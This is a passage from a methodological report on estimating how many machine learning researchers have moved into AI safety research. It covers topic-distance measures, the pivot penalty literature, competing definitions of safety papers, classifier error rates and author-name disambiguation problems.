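A safety version of Jurgens's design depends on a topic classifier and inherits its errors. Other methods measure how much a researcher's new papers differ in topic from their old ones, whatever the new topic is, so they don't require deciding at the start what counts as safety. These methods come from the science of science, the quantitative study of research, and most of the evidence is about physicists or about all fields together.

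### The distance formula

Each method turns a set of papers into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The numbers might count how many of the papers fall under each topic, or how often the papers cite each journal. If *a* is the vector for an author's earlier work and *b* the vector for the later work, then:

*distance = 1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)*

Jurgens used cosine similarity to compare migrators with stayers. Subtracting that similarity from 1 gives a measure of change, where 0 means the same mix as before and 1 means nothing in common.

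Suppose that an author's earlier papers contain 70 references and a new paper contains 35:

| Journal cited | Earlier papers | New paper |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision journal | 30 | 0 |
| General machine learning journal | 40 | 20 |
| Computer security journal | 0 | 15 |

Only the middle row contributes to the numerator, which is 40 × 20 = 800. The denominator is 50 × 25 = 1,250, so the similarity is 0.64 and the distance is 0.36. A new paper with 40 and 30 references in the last two rows would give the same result, because only the proportions matter.

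### How far physicists drift over a career

Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, applied this formula to papers in American Physical Society journals from 1976 to 2009. These papers carry codes from a standard classification of physics, which gave 67 main topics. The method still relied on labels, but they covered all of physics, and nobody had to decide where one disputed field began and ended.

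Jia and colleagues compared each author's first eight papers with their last eight, which limited the sample to 14,715 people with at least 16 papers. The number of people fell exponentially as the distance between the two sets of papers grew, so most had changed little and complete changes were very rare. The results were similar with six or ten papers instead of eight, and when comparing only people who published at similar rates.

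To explain this pattern, they altered the publication records in three ways and measured the distances again:

- When they kept only an author's first paper on each combination of topics, middling distances became the most common. Repeated work on a few core subjects therefore keeps people close to where they started.
- When they shuffled the order of each author's papers, large changes became much rarer. Real careers drift away from older subjects, and people seldom go back.
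- When they replaced each combination of topics with a random one, most authors appeared to have moved a long way. Real moves are mostly to nearby subjects.

If machine learning researchers behave the same way, most who enter safety will come from neighbouring topics. A vision researcher would be more likely to take up interpretability than AI control.

Jia and colleagues also reproduced the distribution with a simple simulation in which a scientist wanders at random along a line. Each spot on the line may hold a limited number of results, and the scientist publishes a paper each time they find one. Topics change gradually with distance from the start. Some simulated scientists end up far from where they began, although nothing in the model draws them there. A study that found several hundred established researchers now working on safety would therefore need to estimate how many of them would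 have moved there through ordinary drift.

The formula also helps distinguish researchers who moved into safety from those who write an occasional safety paper. Suppose an author's first eight papers are all on computer vision. If one of the last eight is on safety and the rest are still on vision, the distance is only 0.01. It is 0.29 if four of the eight are on safety and 0.68 if six are. But few people who write safety papers have 16 papers to compare. The study also probably understates large changes, because physicists who left for biology would have published outside these journals.

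### How often scientists switch

A comparison of the two ends of a career does not show how often someone changed topic in between. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, followed physicists from one paper to the next, and replaced the topic codes with references:

1. They linked two papers by the same scientist if both cited at least one work in common.
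2. An algorithm divided each scientist's papers into groups with many links inside them and few between them. Groups of three or more papers counted as topics.
3. They put the papers in order of time and calculated how often one paper and the next belonged to different topics.

The data came from the same society's journals, this time from 1893 to 2010, and the main analysis covered the 3,420 scientists with at least 50 papers there. They typically had about four topics each. Papers in the same group tended to share classification codes, so the groups seem to match real subjects. A check on 9,818 computer scientists led to similar conclusions.

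Zeng and colleagues compared generations of scientists over the same number of career years. Over the twentieth century, the number of topics per scientist hardly changed, but scientists became more likely to switch topics from one paper to the next. Earlier generations stayed on one topic longer before starting another, while later generations worked on several almost at once. The trend disappeared when Zeng and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's papers, so growth in the number of papers and scientists alone does not explain it.

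An author who publishes six papers on topics A and B in the order AAABBB switches topic once, while one who publishes them in the order ABABAB switches five times. A researcher who leaves an old subject for AI safety should have a record like AAABBB. A professor who runs a safety project alongside a vision project will have one closer to ABABAB, so counting switches would make the professor seem more mobile. Alternating has become more common, so one safety paper after a run of other work is now weaker evidence that someone has left their old subject.

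Some switches may also reflect the choices of co-authors. In *Collaboration and topic switches in science*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2024) found that the chance of starting a new topic rises with a scholar's number of previous collaborators. To test for this, Zeng and colleagues removed papers for which a scientist deserved little of the credit, and the patterns they had found remained.

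The most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less than average during roughly the first twelve years of their careers and more than average later. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less than average throughout their careers.

### The pivot penalty

A much larger study, *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), measured the distance for 37 million papers published between 1970 and 2020 across all fields. It represented each paper's references as a vector that counts the journals cited. An author's pivot size is the distance between the references in a new paper and those in the same author's papers from the previous three years. For papers with several authors, the study averaged their pivot sizes.

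Hill and colleagues found that papers with larger pivots have less impact, a pattern they call the pivot penalty. Citations to the papers with the smallest pivots were about 30% above the average for their field and year, while citations to those with the largest were about 55% below it. Preprints with larger pivots were also less likely to become published papers. Among 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots did so within five years, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest.

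They also compared pivot size with ordinary changes of field. The average pivot size was about 0.7 when an author published in a new one of 22 broad fields, and about 0.5 otherwise. Even authors who stay in one field therefore have an average pivot size well above zero, and no obvious cutoff separates those who have moved from those who have not.

If the penalty applies to safety, converts' early safety papers would be less likely to pass peer review, so a corpus of accepted papers would understate the share of converts. Weighting papers by citations would lower the measured share further.

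#### Does switching cause the penalty?

Researchers who pivot may differ from those who stay. A researcher might leave a subject because the work is going badly, and might have written less successful papers even without moving. Hill and colleagues addressed this partly by comparing papers by the same researcher. That removes lasting differences between people, but not the effect of a bad year that leads to both the move and the weak paper.

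Hill and colleagues' stronger test used retractions. When a journal withdraws a paper, researchers who have built on it have a reason to change topic, whatever their own abilities. The team identified 18,505 authors who had cited a later-retracted paper at least twice, and compared them with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group made larger pivots and wrote fewer highly cited papers. This is good evidence that researchers write fewer highly cited papers when they are forced to change topic. It is weaker evidence about people who move because a new subject attracts them, as most people entering safety presumably do.

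The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer parallel, since it drew researchers to an urgent new subject. In more than 80% of fields, researchers who wrote COVID-19 papers in 2020 had longer careers and better-cited earlier work, on average, than those who did not. Prolific researchers had more chances to write at least one such paper, so this may not mean that senior people were more willing to move. Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 59.5% of fields for COVID-19 papers and in 89.5% for other papers that year. The urgency of a new subject may weaken this association, although some fields had only about twenty COVID-19 papers, and small samples give erratic results.

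Evidence from machine learning itself points the other way. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) follows more than 5,000 researchers who published at leading machine learning venues in the decade before 2012, when deep learning began to displace older statistical methods. It compares the text of each person's new papers with that of their past ones. After 2012, researchers who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers but had less impact. Previously successful researchers were slower to adapt. Bao and colleagues limit their claims to fast changes of this kind, and the recent growth of AI safety may or may not be one.

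The penalty may also begin before researchers have established a reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants who change discipline fare worse in doctoral admissions. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three-quarters of this penalty. Applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. These findings also matter for field-trained safety researchers, since many of them must have taken their first degree in something else.

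All of these studies can miss people who tried a new subject and published nothing on it. Of the researchers who tried to move into safety, a safety corpus includes only those who published on it, so their papers cannot show how difficult the move was for everyone who tried.

### What distances would add for safety

Counts of people who moved into safety are hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers change topic anyway. Suppose a study follows 10,000 established machine learning authors, and 15% of them change their main topic within three years. If safety accounts for 6% of papers and the movers spread across topics in proportion to size, ordinary topic changes would bring about 90 of them into safety. If the study found 400, safety would be attracting far more researchers than ordinary topic changes would explain.

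Distances can also help separate a real change of work from new wording. An author can easily add the word "safety" to an abstract, but references tend to reflect the methods and problems the author actually works on. Zeng and colleagues calculated the share of each scientist's papers that had no references in common with any of that person's earlier papers, and the most common value was about one in five. A safety study could calculate the same share for researchers' first safety papers. If most of those papers shared many references with the researchers' earlier work, relabelling would be a serious explanation for part of the growth.

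This test would misjudge some people. A researcher who moves from explaining image classifiers to explaining language models may ask new questions but keep many of the same references. Someone who only changes the wording may add a paragraph of safety citations to the introduction. The study should therefore require a paper to share several references with earlier work before counting it as a continuation, and someone should read a sample of the papers to check the results.

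### Where the measures fail for machine learning

Journal vectors work badly for machine learning because its papers cite the same few venues whatever their topic. A paper on image generation and a paper on scalable oversight may both draw most of their references from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and arXiv, so the measured distance for an author who moved between those subjects could be close to zero.

Hill and colleagues describe an error in the opposite direction, which occurs because publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal. Someone who cited NeurIPS 2021 in an earlier paper and NeurIPS 2024 in a new one appears to have changed journals, even if both papers are on the same subject. A study could merge the yearly proceedings, but that would bring back the problem of too few venues.

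*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review published by The Unjournal, also questions the use of journals instead of fields. Hill and colleagues still find a penalty when they use 154 fields, but only 5% of papers then have a pivot above 0.5. Fields would be even less useful for measuring moves into AI safety, since most safety papers probably have the same one or two field codes as the rest of machine learning.

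Shared references are more precise because they identify individual works, but a safety study should ignore the most widely cited works or give them less weight. Thousands of machine learning papers on unrelated subjects cite the same paper on the transformer, the design behind most language models, and a rule that links any two papers with a common reference would link them all.

The other option is to compare text. *Return of the solo author* (2026), a study of how the division of labour in science is changing, used SPECTER2, a language model that turns a paper into 768 numbers so that papers on similar subjects get similar numbers. The study averaged the numbers over each group of papers and applied the formula above to the averages. The same method could compare one author's papers from before and after a given year. But text distances also depend on wording, so on their own they could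 make a rewritten abstract look like a change of topic.

A distance measures how far an author has moved but not toward which topic. A vision researcher who turned to protein design would score higher than one who turned from attacks on image classifiers to jailbreaks, though only the second now works on the safety of language models. *Return of the solo author* used two opposing lists of keywords to select two sets of papers, took the difference between their average positions as an axis, and scored every paper by its position along that axis. To capture direction, a safety study could build a similar axis from ordinary machine learning papers to safety papers and measure how far each author had moved along it. The choice of keywords would then affect which authors appeared to have moved, as it does with a topic classifier.

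## How the definition of a safety paper changes the estimate

Whether a researcher has moved into safety depends on which papers count as safety papers. That definition affects the estimate by determining both how many safety papers there are and how many of their authors were already writing about safety.

### Four definitions

ETO has the broadest definition of any large attempt to label safety papers. It covers research that aims to make AI systems work as intended in real-world use, with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness, explainability, bias and alignment with human values. It leaves out most work on privacy-preserving learning, philosophical argument about what fairness is, and research agendas. The exclusion of research agendas might rule out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

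To apply the definition, staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, labelled articles by hand over several rounds. They then wrote simple rules, such as keyword matches, for judging whether an article is about safety. They kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%, used them to roughly label a large training set, and trained a classifier on that set.

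The classifier found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research by ETO's estimate. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters of safety research, though both subjects count as ethics under most other definitions.

ETO warns that the model sometimes produces false positives, and its description of the definition doesn't report the finished classifier's precision or recall. Because only 2% of articles are on the topic, even a low false positive rate can substantially inflate the count. The totals imply about 2.2 million AI articles outside safety, so if the classifier wrongly labelled 0.5% of them as safety, about 11,000 of the 45,000 articles labelled as safety would be mistakes. The 2% also depends on what counts as AI research. When CSET compared ways of finding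 AI papers, some methods had lower recall at important conferences than a classifier built on arXiv papers.

Some of ETO's rules used the year of publication, which could distort a study of careers. If the finished classifier learned to do the same, it might label a robustness paper from 2022 as safety and a similar one from 2016 as something else, so an author who wrote both would seem to have moved into safety.

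Roytburg and Miller also define safety broadly. Their keywords range from "corrigibility" (whether a system lets people correct it) and "power-seeking" to "explainability", "human feedback" and "testing". They instructed a language model to accept a paper only if its main contribution was to safety or ethics. They told it to count robustness and interpretability as safety, and fairness and privacy as ethics, and to reject datasets and surveys that contributed nothing new to either field.

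The AI Safety Research Tracker separates safety from two related classes, one for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI and the other for ethics and fairness.

The narrowest definition comes from *Whose Safety?*, in which Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro examine how safety research treats racial harm. They count as safety papers those on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They chose this definition because it determines which risks trigger action under AI companies' safety policies. They found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 at ten conferences.

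The four definitions treat the borderline topics differently. Preference training, in the last row, means adjusting a model with people's judgments of its answers.

| Topic | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | The Tracker | *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety, if it gives general insight into how models work |
| Robustness | Safety | Safety | Adversarial robustness is safety, other reliability work is not | Safety for language models and agents, but not for narrow vision models |
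| Explainability | Safety | Safety | Reliability | Reliability, or ethics if the explanations are for affected people |
| Privacy | Mostly outside | Ethics | No rule stated | Ethics, except attacks that extract data from language models |
| Fairness | Bias in systems is safety, theories of fairness are not | Ethics | Ethics | Ethics, unless a paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models |
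| Preference training | Safety, if it aims at alignment | Safety | Safety | Safety |

The totals are a poor guide to how much the definitions differ, because ETO searched journals, preprints and conferences in every field. ETO's total is about twenty times that of *Whose Safety?*, but the shares are closer. From 2019 to 2023, about 0.9% of papers at three conferences fit the Tracker's definition, compared with ETO's 2% for a similar period.

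### Boundaries based on citations, motives and authors

Earlier projects defined safety papers differently. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used a CSET map that groups papers by their citations to one another. Toner and Acharya found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a safety keyword and at least half were about AI. They kept 13 after reading titles, then read samples of abstracts and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of papers were relevant.

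The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers, estimated at under 1% of AI research. Of these, 6,154 were on robustness, 5,004 on interpretability and 4,039 on reward learning, in which a system works out its goal from people's behaviour or feedback rather than from a fixed formula.

Toner and Acharya found interpretability much harder to judge than robustness. They left out a cluster on models whose internal features match real-world concepts, because researchers often pursue such models for other reasons. They included work on robots that learn by watching people, but called it a borderline decision. Much of the reward learning research seemed intended to make robots more responsive to individual users. A roboticist in one of the included clusters would count as a safety researcher even if they had never written about safety.

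The map also changed between the analysis and publication, and the eight clusters no longer exist in their original form. If a study of careers used a map like this, an author's label could change without the author publishing anything new.

Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment papers and forum posts for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). They found that a classifier trained on these texts could identify relevant papers missing from the collection.

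Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, included only papers that stated a clear need for safe AI as part of their motivation. They searched two databases for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", which gave 2,666 results, and found 117 more by following references. After reading them, they kept 383. The largest group of these dealt with noise and outliers in data, a traditional robustness topic.

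*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* applies the same criteria, and some of its 1,780 safety papers come from selected labs and authors.

### The same papers under two definitions

An appendix to *Whose Safety?* contains the only direct comparison of two definitions. Silva and Oduro matched papers by title, conference and year, and found 4,317 of the 5,446 papers that Roytburg and Miller had taken from the same conferences. This table shows how Silva and Oduro's first-stage classifier (columns) sorted the matched papers in each of Roytburg and Miller's categories (rows).

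| Roytburg and Miller | Papers | Safety | Ethics | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two projects mostly agree about ethics, but Roytburg and Miller count explainability as part of safety. Only about 26% of that combined group falls in the narrower safety class.

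Silva and Oduro attribute the gap to Roytburg and Miller's broader definition, which includes robustness, uncertainty, verification and all explainability. Adding Silva and Oduro's reliability class to safety, as they suggest for anyone who prefers a broader definition, would recover only 58% of the 1,882 papers. Nearly a third were classified as general machine learning, often because their abstracts used safety words in another sense. One example is conservative reinforcement learning, which makes a learning system cautious about actions it has little data on.

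Roytburg and Miller's set is broader, but it probably lacks more than half of the papers that Silva and Oduro's first stage labelled as safety. That stage labelled 3,172 papers as safety across the whole corpus, and about 680 of them are among the matched papers in the table. Roytburg and Miller's data lack some of the 2025 conferences, and about a fifth of their papers had no match, but the estimate of more than half makes generous allowances for both.

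The keyword search is the likely reason. Roytburg and Miller tested it on 75 safety papers and it found 91% of them, but they had drawn those papers from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. They also tested it on 75 unrelated papers, 41% of which matched a safety keyword. In the main run, only 13% of NeurIPS papers and about 6% of ICLR and ICML papers matched any keyword. The main search must therefore have been stricter than the one they tested, and it probably missed more than 9% of safety papers.

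Combining the two datasets to trace careers would therefore cause problems, because an author could have a long safety record in one and none in the other for reasons that have little to do with the author's work.

### How firm the narrow labels are

Silva and Oduro labelled the papers in their dataset in two stages. A DeepSeek model, told to keep doubtful cases, first marked 3,172 of the 69,290 papers as safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. A second DeepSeek model then scored how central safety was to each of those, with 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal of equal weight with others and 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro removed the papers that scored 1, which left 2,182.

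They repeated both stages on samples with Gemma, a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first stage. On whether a paper passed the second stage they agreed 85% of the time, but much of that could be luck, since most papers pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

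The second stage had a kappa of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61), where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An alternative measure, which is more stable when one label is much more common than the others, gave 0.79. Both figures are for safety and ethics papers combined.

The reported figures also imply that Gemma was less strict than DeepSeek. Observed agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.46 put chance agreement at about 72%. Since DeepSeek passed 77% of papers, Gemma must have passed about 90%. If that rate held for safety papers alone, the total would be nearly 2,900 instead of 2,182.

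Silva and Oduro's own review supports the stricter count. One of them read the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed about the second stage and agreed with DeepSeek on 29. An outside reader would have been a better judge, but a result this lopsided is still some evidence.

Roytburg and Miller's validation is weaker than it looks. They report a kappa of 0.925 between two human annotators, who agreed on 111 of 120 decisions. But 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure appears to be the raw agreement rate, not corrected for chance.

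Uncertain labels affect which authors are counted more than they affect the yearly number of papers. Silva and Oduro's second stage kept 69% of the papers that the first had marked as safety. If it treated each paper independently, an author with two such papers would have a 47% chance of having both kept. Requiring two safety papers would then exclude about half of these authors, some of them correctly.

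#### Two similar trends

The Tracker and *Whose Safety?* report nearly the same growth. In both, safety papers made up 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023. The share rose to 4.2% in the Tracker and 4.0% in *Whose Safety?* in 2024, then to 6.1% and 6.4% in 2025. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the projects have similar methods and overlapping data. Both describe their safety class with the words "frontier" and "misalignment", and all 17 of the Tracker's safety subdomains appear among the 19 in *Whose Safety?*. The Tracker's three conferences also supply 59% of the papers in *Whose Safety?*. Both projects used DeepSeek models to read titles and abstracts, so if these models misread a certain kind of abstract, both projects probably made the same mistake.

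The Tracker and *Whose Safety?* still differ on the early years. The Tracker's largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, while in *Whose Safety?* 56% of the 2020 safety papers were on interpretability and understanding models. This has little effect on the trend, because both projects found so few early papers. But a researcher counts as a convert only if they have published outside safety, so the early labels determine who counts as already in the field when it began to grow.

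### Four careers under four definitions

Each of these researchers changed topic after 2022:

| Earlier work and later work | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | The Tracker | *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on image classifiers, then jailbreaks | Already in safety | Already in safety | Probably already in safety | Convert |
| Explaining image classifiers' decisions, then the inner workings of language models | Already in safety | Already in safety | Convert | Convert |
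| Bias in hiring software, then tests of whether chatbots give harmful answers | Already in safety | Convert | Convert | Convert |
| Privacy-preserving learning, then attacks that extract training data from language models | Probably a convert | Unclear | Unclear | Convert |

At most one of the four counts as a convert under ETO's definition, but all four do under the definition in *Whose Safety?*. The choice of categories also changed the result, on a smaller scale, in Jurgens's study, where authors who had changed venue seemed to keep their topics under coarse categories but change them under fine ones.

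Suppose 1,000 people now publish regularly on the safety of language models. Of these, 150 began there, 400 came from robustness, explainability or fairness, and 450 came from the rest of machine learning. If the definition of a safety paper excludes robustness, explainability and fairness, 850 of the 1,000 moved into safety, or 85%. If it includes them, only 450 did, or 45%.

A narrow definition usually gives a higher convert share, but not always more converts. Someone who moves from image generation to making image classifiers more robust is a convert only under a broad definition. A study using ETO's labels would find many such people, and they might have no interest in the risks that *Whose Safety?* counts.

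The definition also affects how many newcomers to safety the growth seems to require. ETO counted 45,000 safety articles up to 2023, which implies that tens of thousands of people had already written on safety and could have produced much of what followed. The Tracker found only 215 safety papers up to 2023, so most of the people who wrote the next 2,113 must have been new to safety as the Tracker defines it.

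The best definition depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether machine learning researchers are working on the risks of advanced AI needs a narrow definition, which counts the jailbreak researcher as having moved into safety. If the question is whether people have had to learn new skills, the same researcher has hardly moved.

A study could avoid choosing a single definition by labelling each earlier paper as narrow safety, neighbouring work, or everything else. It would then report the share of converts twice, with and without the people who came from neighbouring work. CSET already has classifiers for computer vision, natural language processing and robotics as well as AI safety, and these could show which fields the other converts came from.

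### Converts created by classifier errors

A classifier's mistakes can also produce converts who never moved. Suppose it wrongly labels a fraction *f* of non-safety papers, and each mistake is independent of the others. An author with *n* non-safety papers then has at least one false safety label with probability:

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

With *f* at 0.5% and *n* at 10, the result is 4.9%, so about 4,900 of 100,000 such authors would seem to have written on safety. That is a lot for a field of this size. The 2,182 papers in *Whose Safety?* would list about 11,000 names if each had five authors, and many people appear more than once.

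Requiring two safety papers removes most of these false converts. The chance of two or more false labels is:

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ − n f (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹*

For the same author, the chance of at least two false labels is about 0.11%, or 110 people in 100,000. The rule works less well for senior researchers, since an author with 60 papers has a 3.7% chance. Last authors often have records that long, so a study of lab heads would need a stricter rule, such as a minimum share of recent papers on safety.

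#### When errors cluster by author

The calculation assumes that mistakes are spread randomly across authors, but a classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar papers, and one person's papers are usually similar. Someone who works on conservative reinforcement learning, for example, will use words such as "safe" in most abstracts, so if the classifier mislabels one of their papers, it will probably mislabel several.

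Suppose that all the errors fall on 1% of the authors, and that the classifier wrongly labels half of each of these people's papers. The average error rate is still 0.5%, so a test on a random sample of papers would look the same as before. The number of false converts is very different:

| False safety labels needed | Errors spread at random | Errors clustered on 1% of authors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 4,900 | 999 |
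| At least two | 110 | 989 |
| At least three | 1 or 2 | 945 |

The figures are for 100,000 authors with ten papers each. When errors cluster, the one-paper rule produces fewer false converts than when errors are random, but requiring two papers removes hardly any of them. The two-paper rule therefore produces nine times as many false converts with clustered errors as with random ones. Real errors probably fall between the two cases.

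Finding clustered errors requires checking people as well as papers. This means drawing a random sample of researchers who appear to have moved into safety and reading every paper of theirs that was classified as a safety paper. A second classifier would help only if it made different mistakes, which is a reason to choose a model from another family.

#### Missed papers

A classifier that misses safety papers can cause the opposite error, making a researcher who trained in safety look like a convert. If it finds 80% of safety papers, a student whose first paper is on safety has a 20% chance of appearing to start on another topic. A rule that accepts any earlier non-safety paper as an established record would then count the student as a convert. Requiring three non-safety papers before the first safety paper lowers the risk to 0.8% for a student whose first three papers are all on safety,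 if the errors are independent. But the classifier could miss every paper by a student who avoids the usual vocabulary.

Classification errors can also hide researchers who moved into safety. If a vision researcher moved into safety in 2023 but the classifier wrongly labelled one of their 2017 papers as a safety paper, they would appear to have worked on safety since 2017. When dating someone's first safety paper, a study should therefore ignore an isolated early label unless a person has read the paper and confirmed the label.

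### The same work under a new name

Even a perfect reader of abstracts could be misled by relabelling, in which researchers use safety terms for the same work they would once have called robustness, reliability or better performance. Relabelling need not be dishonest, because vocabulary changes and researchers tend to use the words that reviewers and funders recognise. It may also bring more citations. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article, although the label may not be the cause of the difference.

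The same research can often be described as safety work or as something else. The clusters that Toner and Acharya examined contain methods that serve safety and other purposes. A paper on learning from human feedback could present the same experiments as a way to make a robot more obliging or as a step towards systems that pursue the right goals.

Ren, Basart and colleagues described a related problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a developer could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Their paper is about benchmarks and does not show that researchers have relabelled their work. Silva and Oduro cite it as a reason to exclude general gains in reliability from their safety class.

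Silva and Oduro's two stages give some indirect evidence against widespread relabelling. The second stage removed 990 of the 3,172 papers first marked as safety, mostly because safety was only a side note. But the removed papers made up about 1.5% to 2% of all accepted papers every year, while the share confirmed as safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. If the removed share was 1.5% in both years, about three-quarters of the papers first marked as safety failed the second stage in 2020, compared with about a fifth in 2025.

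If many authors had added a sentence about safety to unrelated work, the proportion of papers that mention safety only as a side note should have grown. The model would still have counted a paper as safety work if its authors had rewritten the whole abstract around safety, because the abstract was its only input.

Relabelling also cannot easily explain the change in the mix of topics. In *Whose Safety?*, the share of safety papers on interpretability and understanding fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the share on attacking or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Much of that newer work concerns chatbots, which few people were studying in 2020. Papers on jailbreaks, for example, may reuse methods from attacks on image classifiers, but they cannot be older work relabelled as safety.

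No published study appears to have measured relabelling directly. One simple test would be to remove words such as "safety" and "alignment" from each abstract and classify it again. Papers that lost their safety label would be the ones classified as safety because of those words. Another test would be to classify papers by their methods and experiments, leaving out the introduction, where authors usually explain why the work matters. Silva and Oduro plan to recode a sample from full texts, which would make the second test possible.

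#### When a new description is a real change

Researchers who relabel their work as safety may also have changed their aims, and aims affect what researchers do. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh go further and argue that robustness work was always safety research, because it continues the concerns of reliability and control engineering. On their view, a robustness researcher who starts to use the word "safety" is describing the work accurately but has not changed fields.

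A researcher who has spent years making image classifiers resist altered inputs may use the same optimisation methods to stop people from getting a chatbot's help with a crime. But the researcher now has to decide which requests count as harmful, how much effort an attacker would spend and what failure rate is acceptable. Recording no change would miss these decisions, which were unnecessary when a failure meant mistaking a panda for a gibbon.

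In later papers, an author who has only changed the wording will probably keep using the same datasets and measures of success, while one with a new aim should gradually replace them. One abstract isn't enough to tell the two apart, but four or five papers over several years might be. Until someone has made that comparison, a study could group authors whose descriptions changed before their methods did separately, and report the share of converts with and without them.

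## Errors from author names, start dates and missing venues

A study can label every paper correctly and still put authors in the wrong group. A database may credit a paper to the wrong person, or the corpus may lack the papers that show what someone worked on before safety. Many of these errors push the convert share in one direction, so a larger sample would not cancel them out.

### Merged and split author profiles

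*A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* (2026) describes two kinds of author error in databases. Lumping puts several people's papers in one profile, and splitting spreads one person's papers across several.

Lumping two people into one profile can create a career change that never happened. Suppose one Wei Wang published on computer vision from 2012 to 2020, and another started a doctorate in 2023 and has published only on safety. If a database merges them, a study will find one vision researcher who moved into safety. Porter (2026) notes in *What It Costs to Trust a Source* that such profiles are hard to spot because real researchers change fields too.

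Very large merged profiles can also hide converts. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* mentions an OpenAlex profile for Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications. If one of the people merged into such a profile had moved into safety, their papers would be a tiny part of the total, and a rule requiring half of recent papers to be on safety would miss that person.

Splitting turns a convert into an apparent beginner, so the study loses a convert and gains a field-trained researcher.

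The combined effect depends on three numbers. Let *c* be the true convert share among safety authors, *s* the fraction of converts whose earlier papers are in another profile, and *m* the fraction of field-trained researchers whose profile includes a namesake's earlier papers:

*measured convert share = c(1 − s) + (1 − c)m*

If *s* is 15% and *m* is 5%, a true share of 80% would appear as 69%, and a true share of 10% would appear as 13%. A study that estimated *s* and *m* by checking a random sample of authors by hand could correct for both:

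*c = (measured share − m) / (1 − s − m)*

### Measured error rates

Porter compared OpenAlex with Dimensions, a competing index, in two main tests. One used publication lists that 30 institutions keep for their staff, and the other used researchers' own ORCID lists. Where an ORCID list matched one index exactly, Porter treated that number of papers as correct and checked the other index against it.

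| | OpenAlex | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with more than one profile | 35.1% | 19.6% |
| Authors with more papers than the agreed number | 39.2% | 12.9% |
| Authors with fewer papers than the agreed number | 23.3% | 9.9% |
| Profiles that span more than 40 institutions | 137,947 | 4,166 |

Both kinds of error therefore seem common in OpenAlex. The comparison may be biased in favor of Dimensions, because Porter works for the company that makes it, Dimensions uses ORCID records to build its profiles, and some of the institutions' lists draw on Dimensions. The tests also cover only journal articles, so the rates for machine learning conferences could differ.

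The most worrying result for a study of AI safety is that OpenAlex puts many new papers by existing researchers in new profiles. Porter took 189,718 papers that Dimensions had recently added to reliable profiles and looked for them in OpenAlex. OpenAlex credited 79% to the same researcher. Of the rest, 66% were in profiles that OpenAlex had created since November 2025, most of which held three papers or fewer. About one new paper in seven was therefore credited to what looked like a beginner. Because most safety papers are recent, a study that relied on OpenAlex could mistake many researchers who moved into safety for students.

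*Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) reports less splitting. Of the 900 researchers sampled from each country, 87 in China and 54 in the United States had several OpenAlex profiles. The study covered only leading journals from 2019 to 2023, and there are more opportunities for someone's record to be split over a longer career.

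#### Semantic Scholar and DBLP

The main test of Semantic Scholar comes from the institute that runs it. *S2AND* (Subramanian, King and colleagues, 2021) uses the B³ F1 score, which combines precision (here, how much of a profile is one person's work) and recall (how much of that person's work the profile contains).

The system that Semantic Scholar used at the time scored an average of 78.4% over seven test sets, and a new model scored 90%. The team then worked on a version for the live site, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to current records. On one set of computer science papers, the two systems scored almost the same, at 93.4% and 94.3%.

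*Building a PubMed knowledge graph* (2020) gives higher figures for Semantic Scholar, with 96.24% precision and 97.66% recall. That test covered people with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Kim and Owen-Smith (2021), in *ORCID-linked labeled data for evaluating author name disambiguation at scale*, found that more than half of the names in a similar NIH set were English and that the people in it were relatively easy to tell apart. Machine learning authors are probably harder to tell apart.

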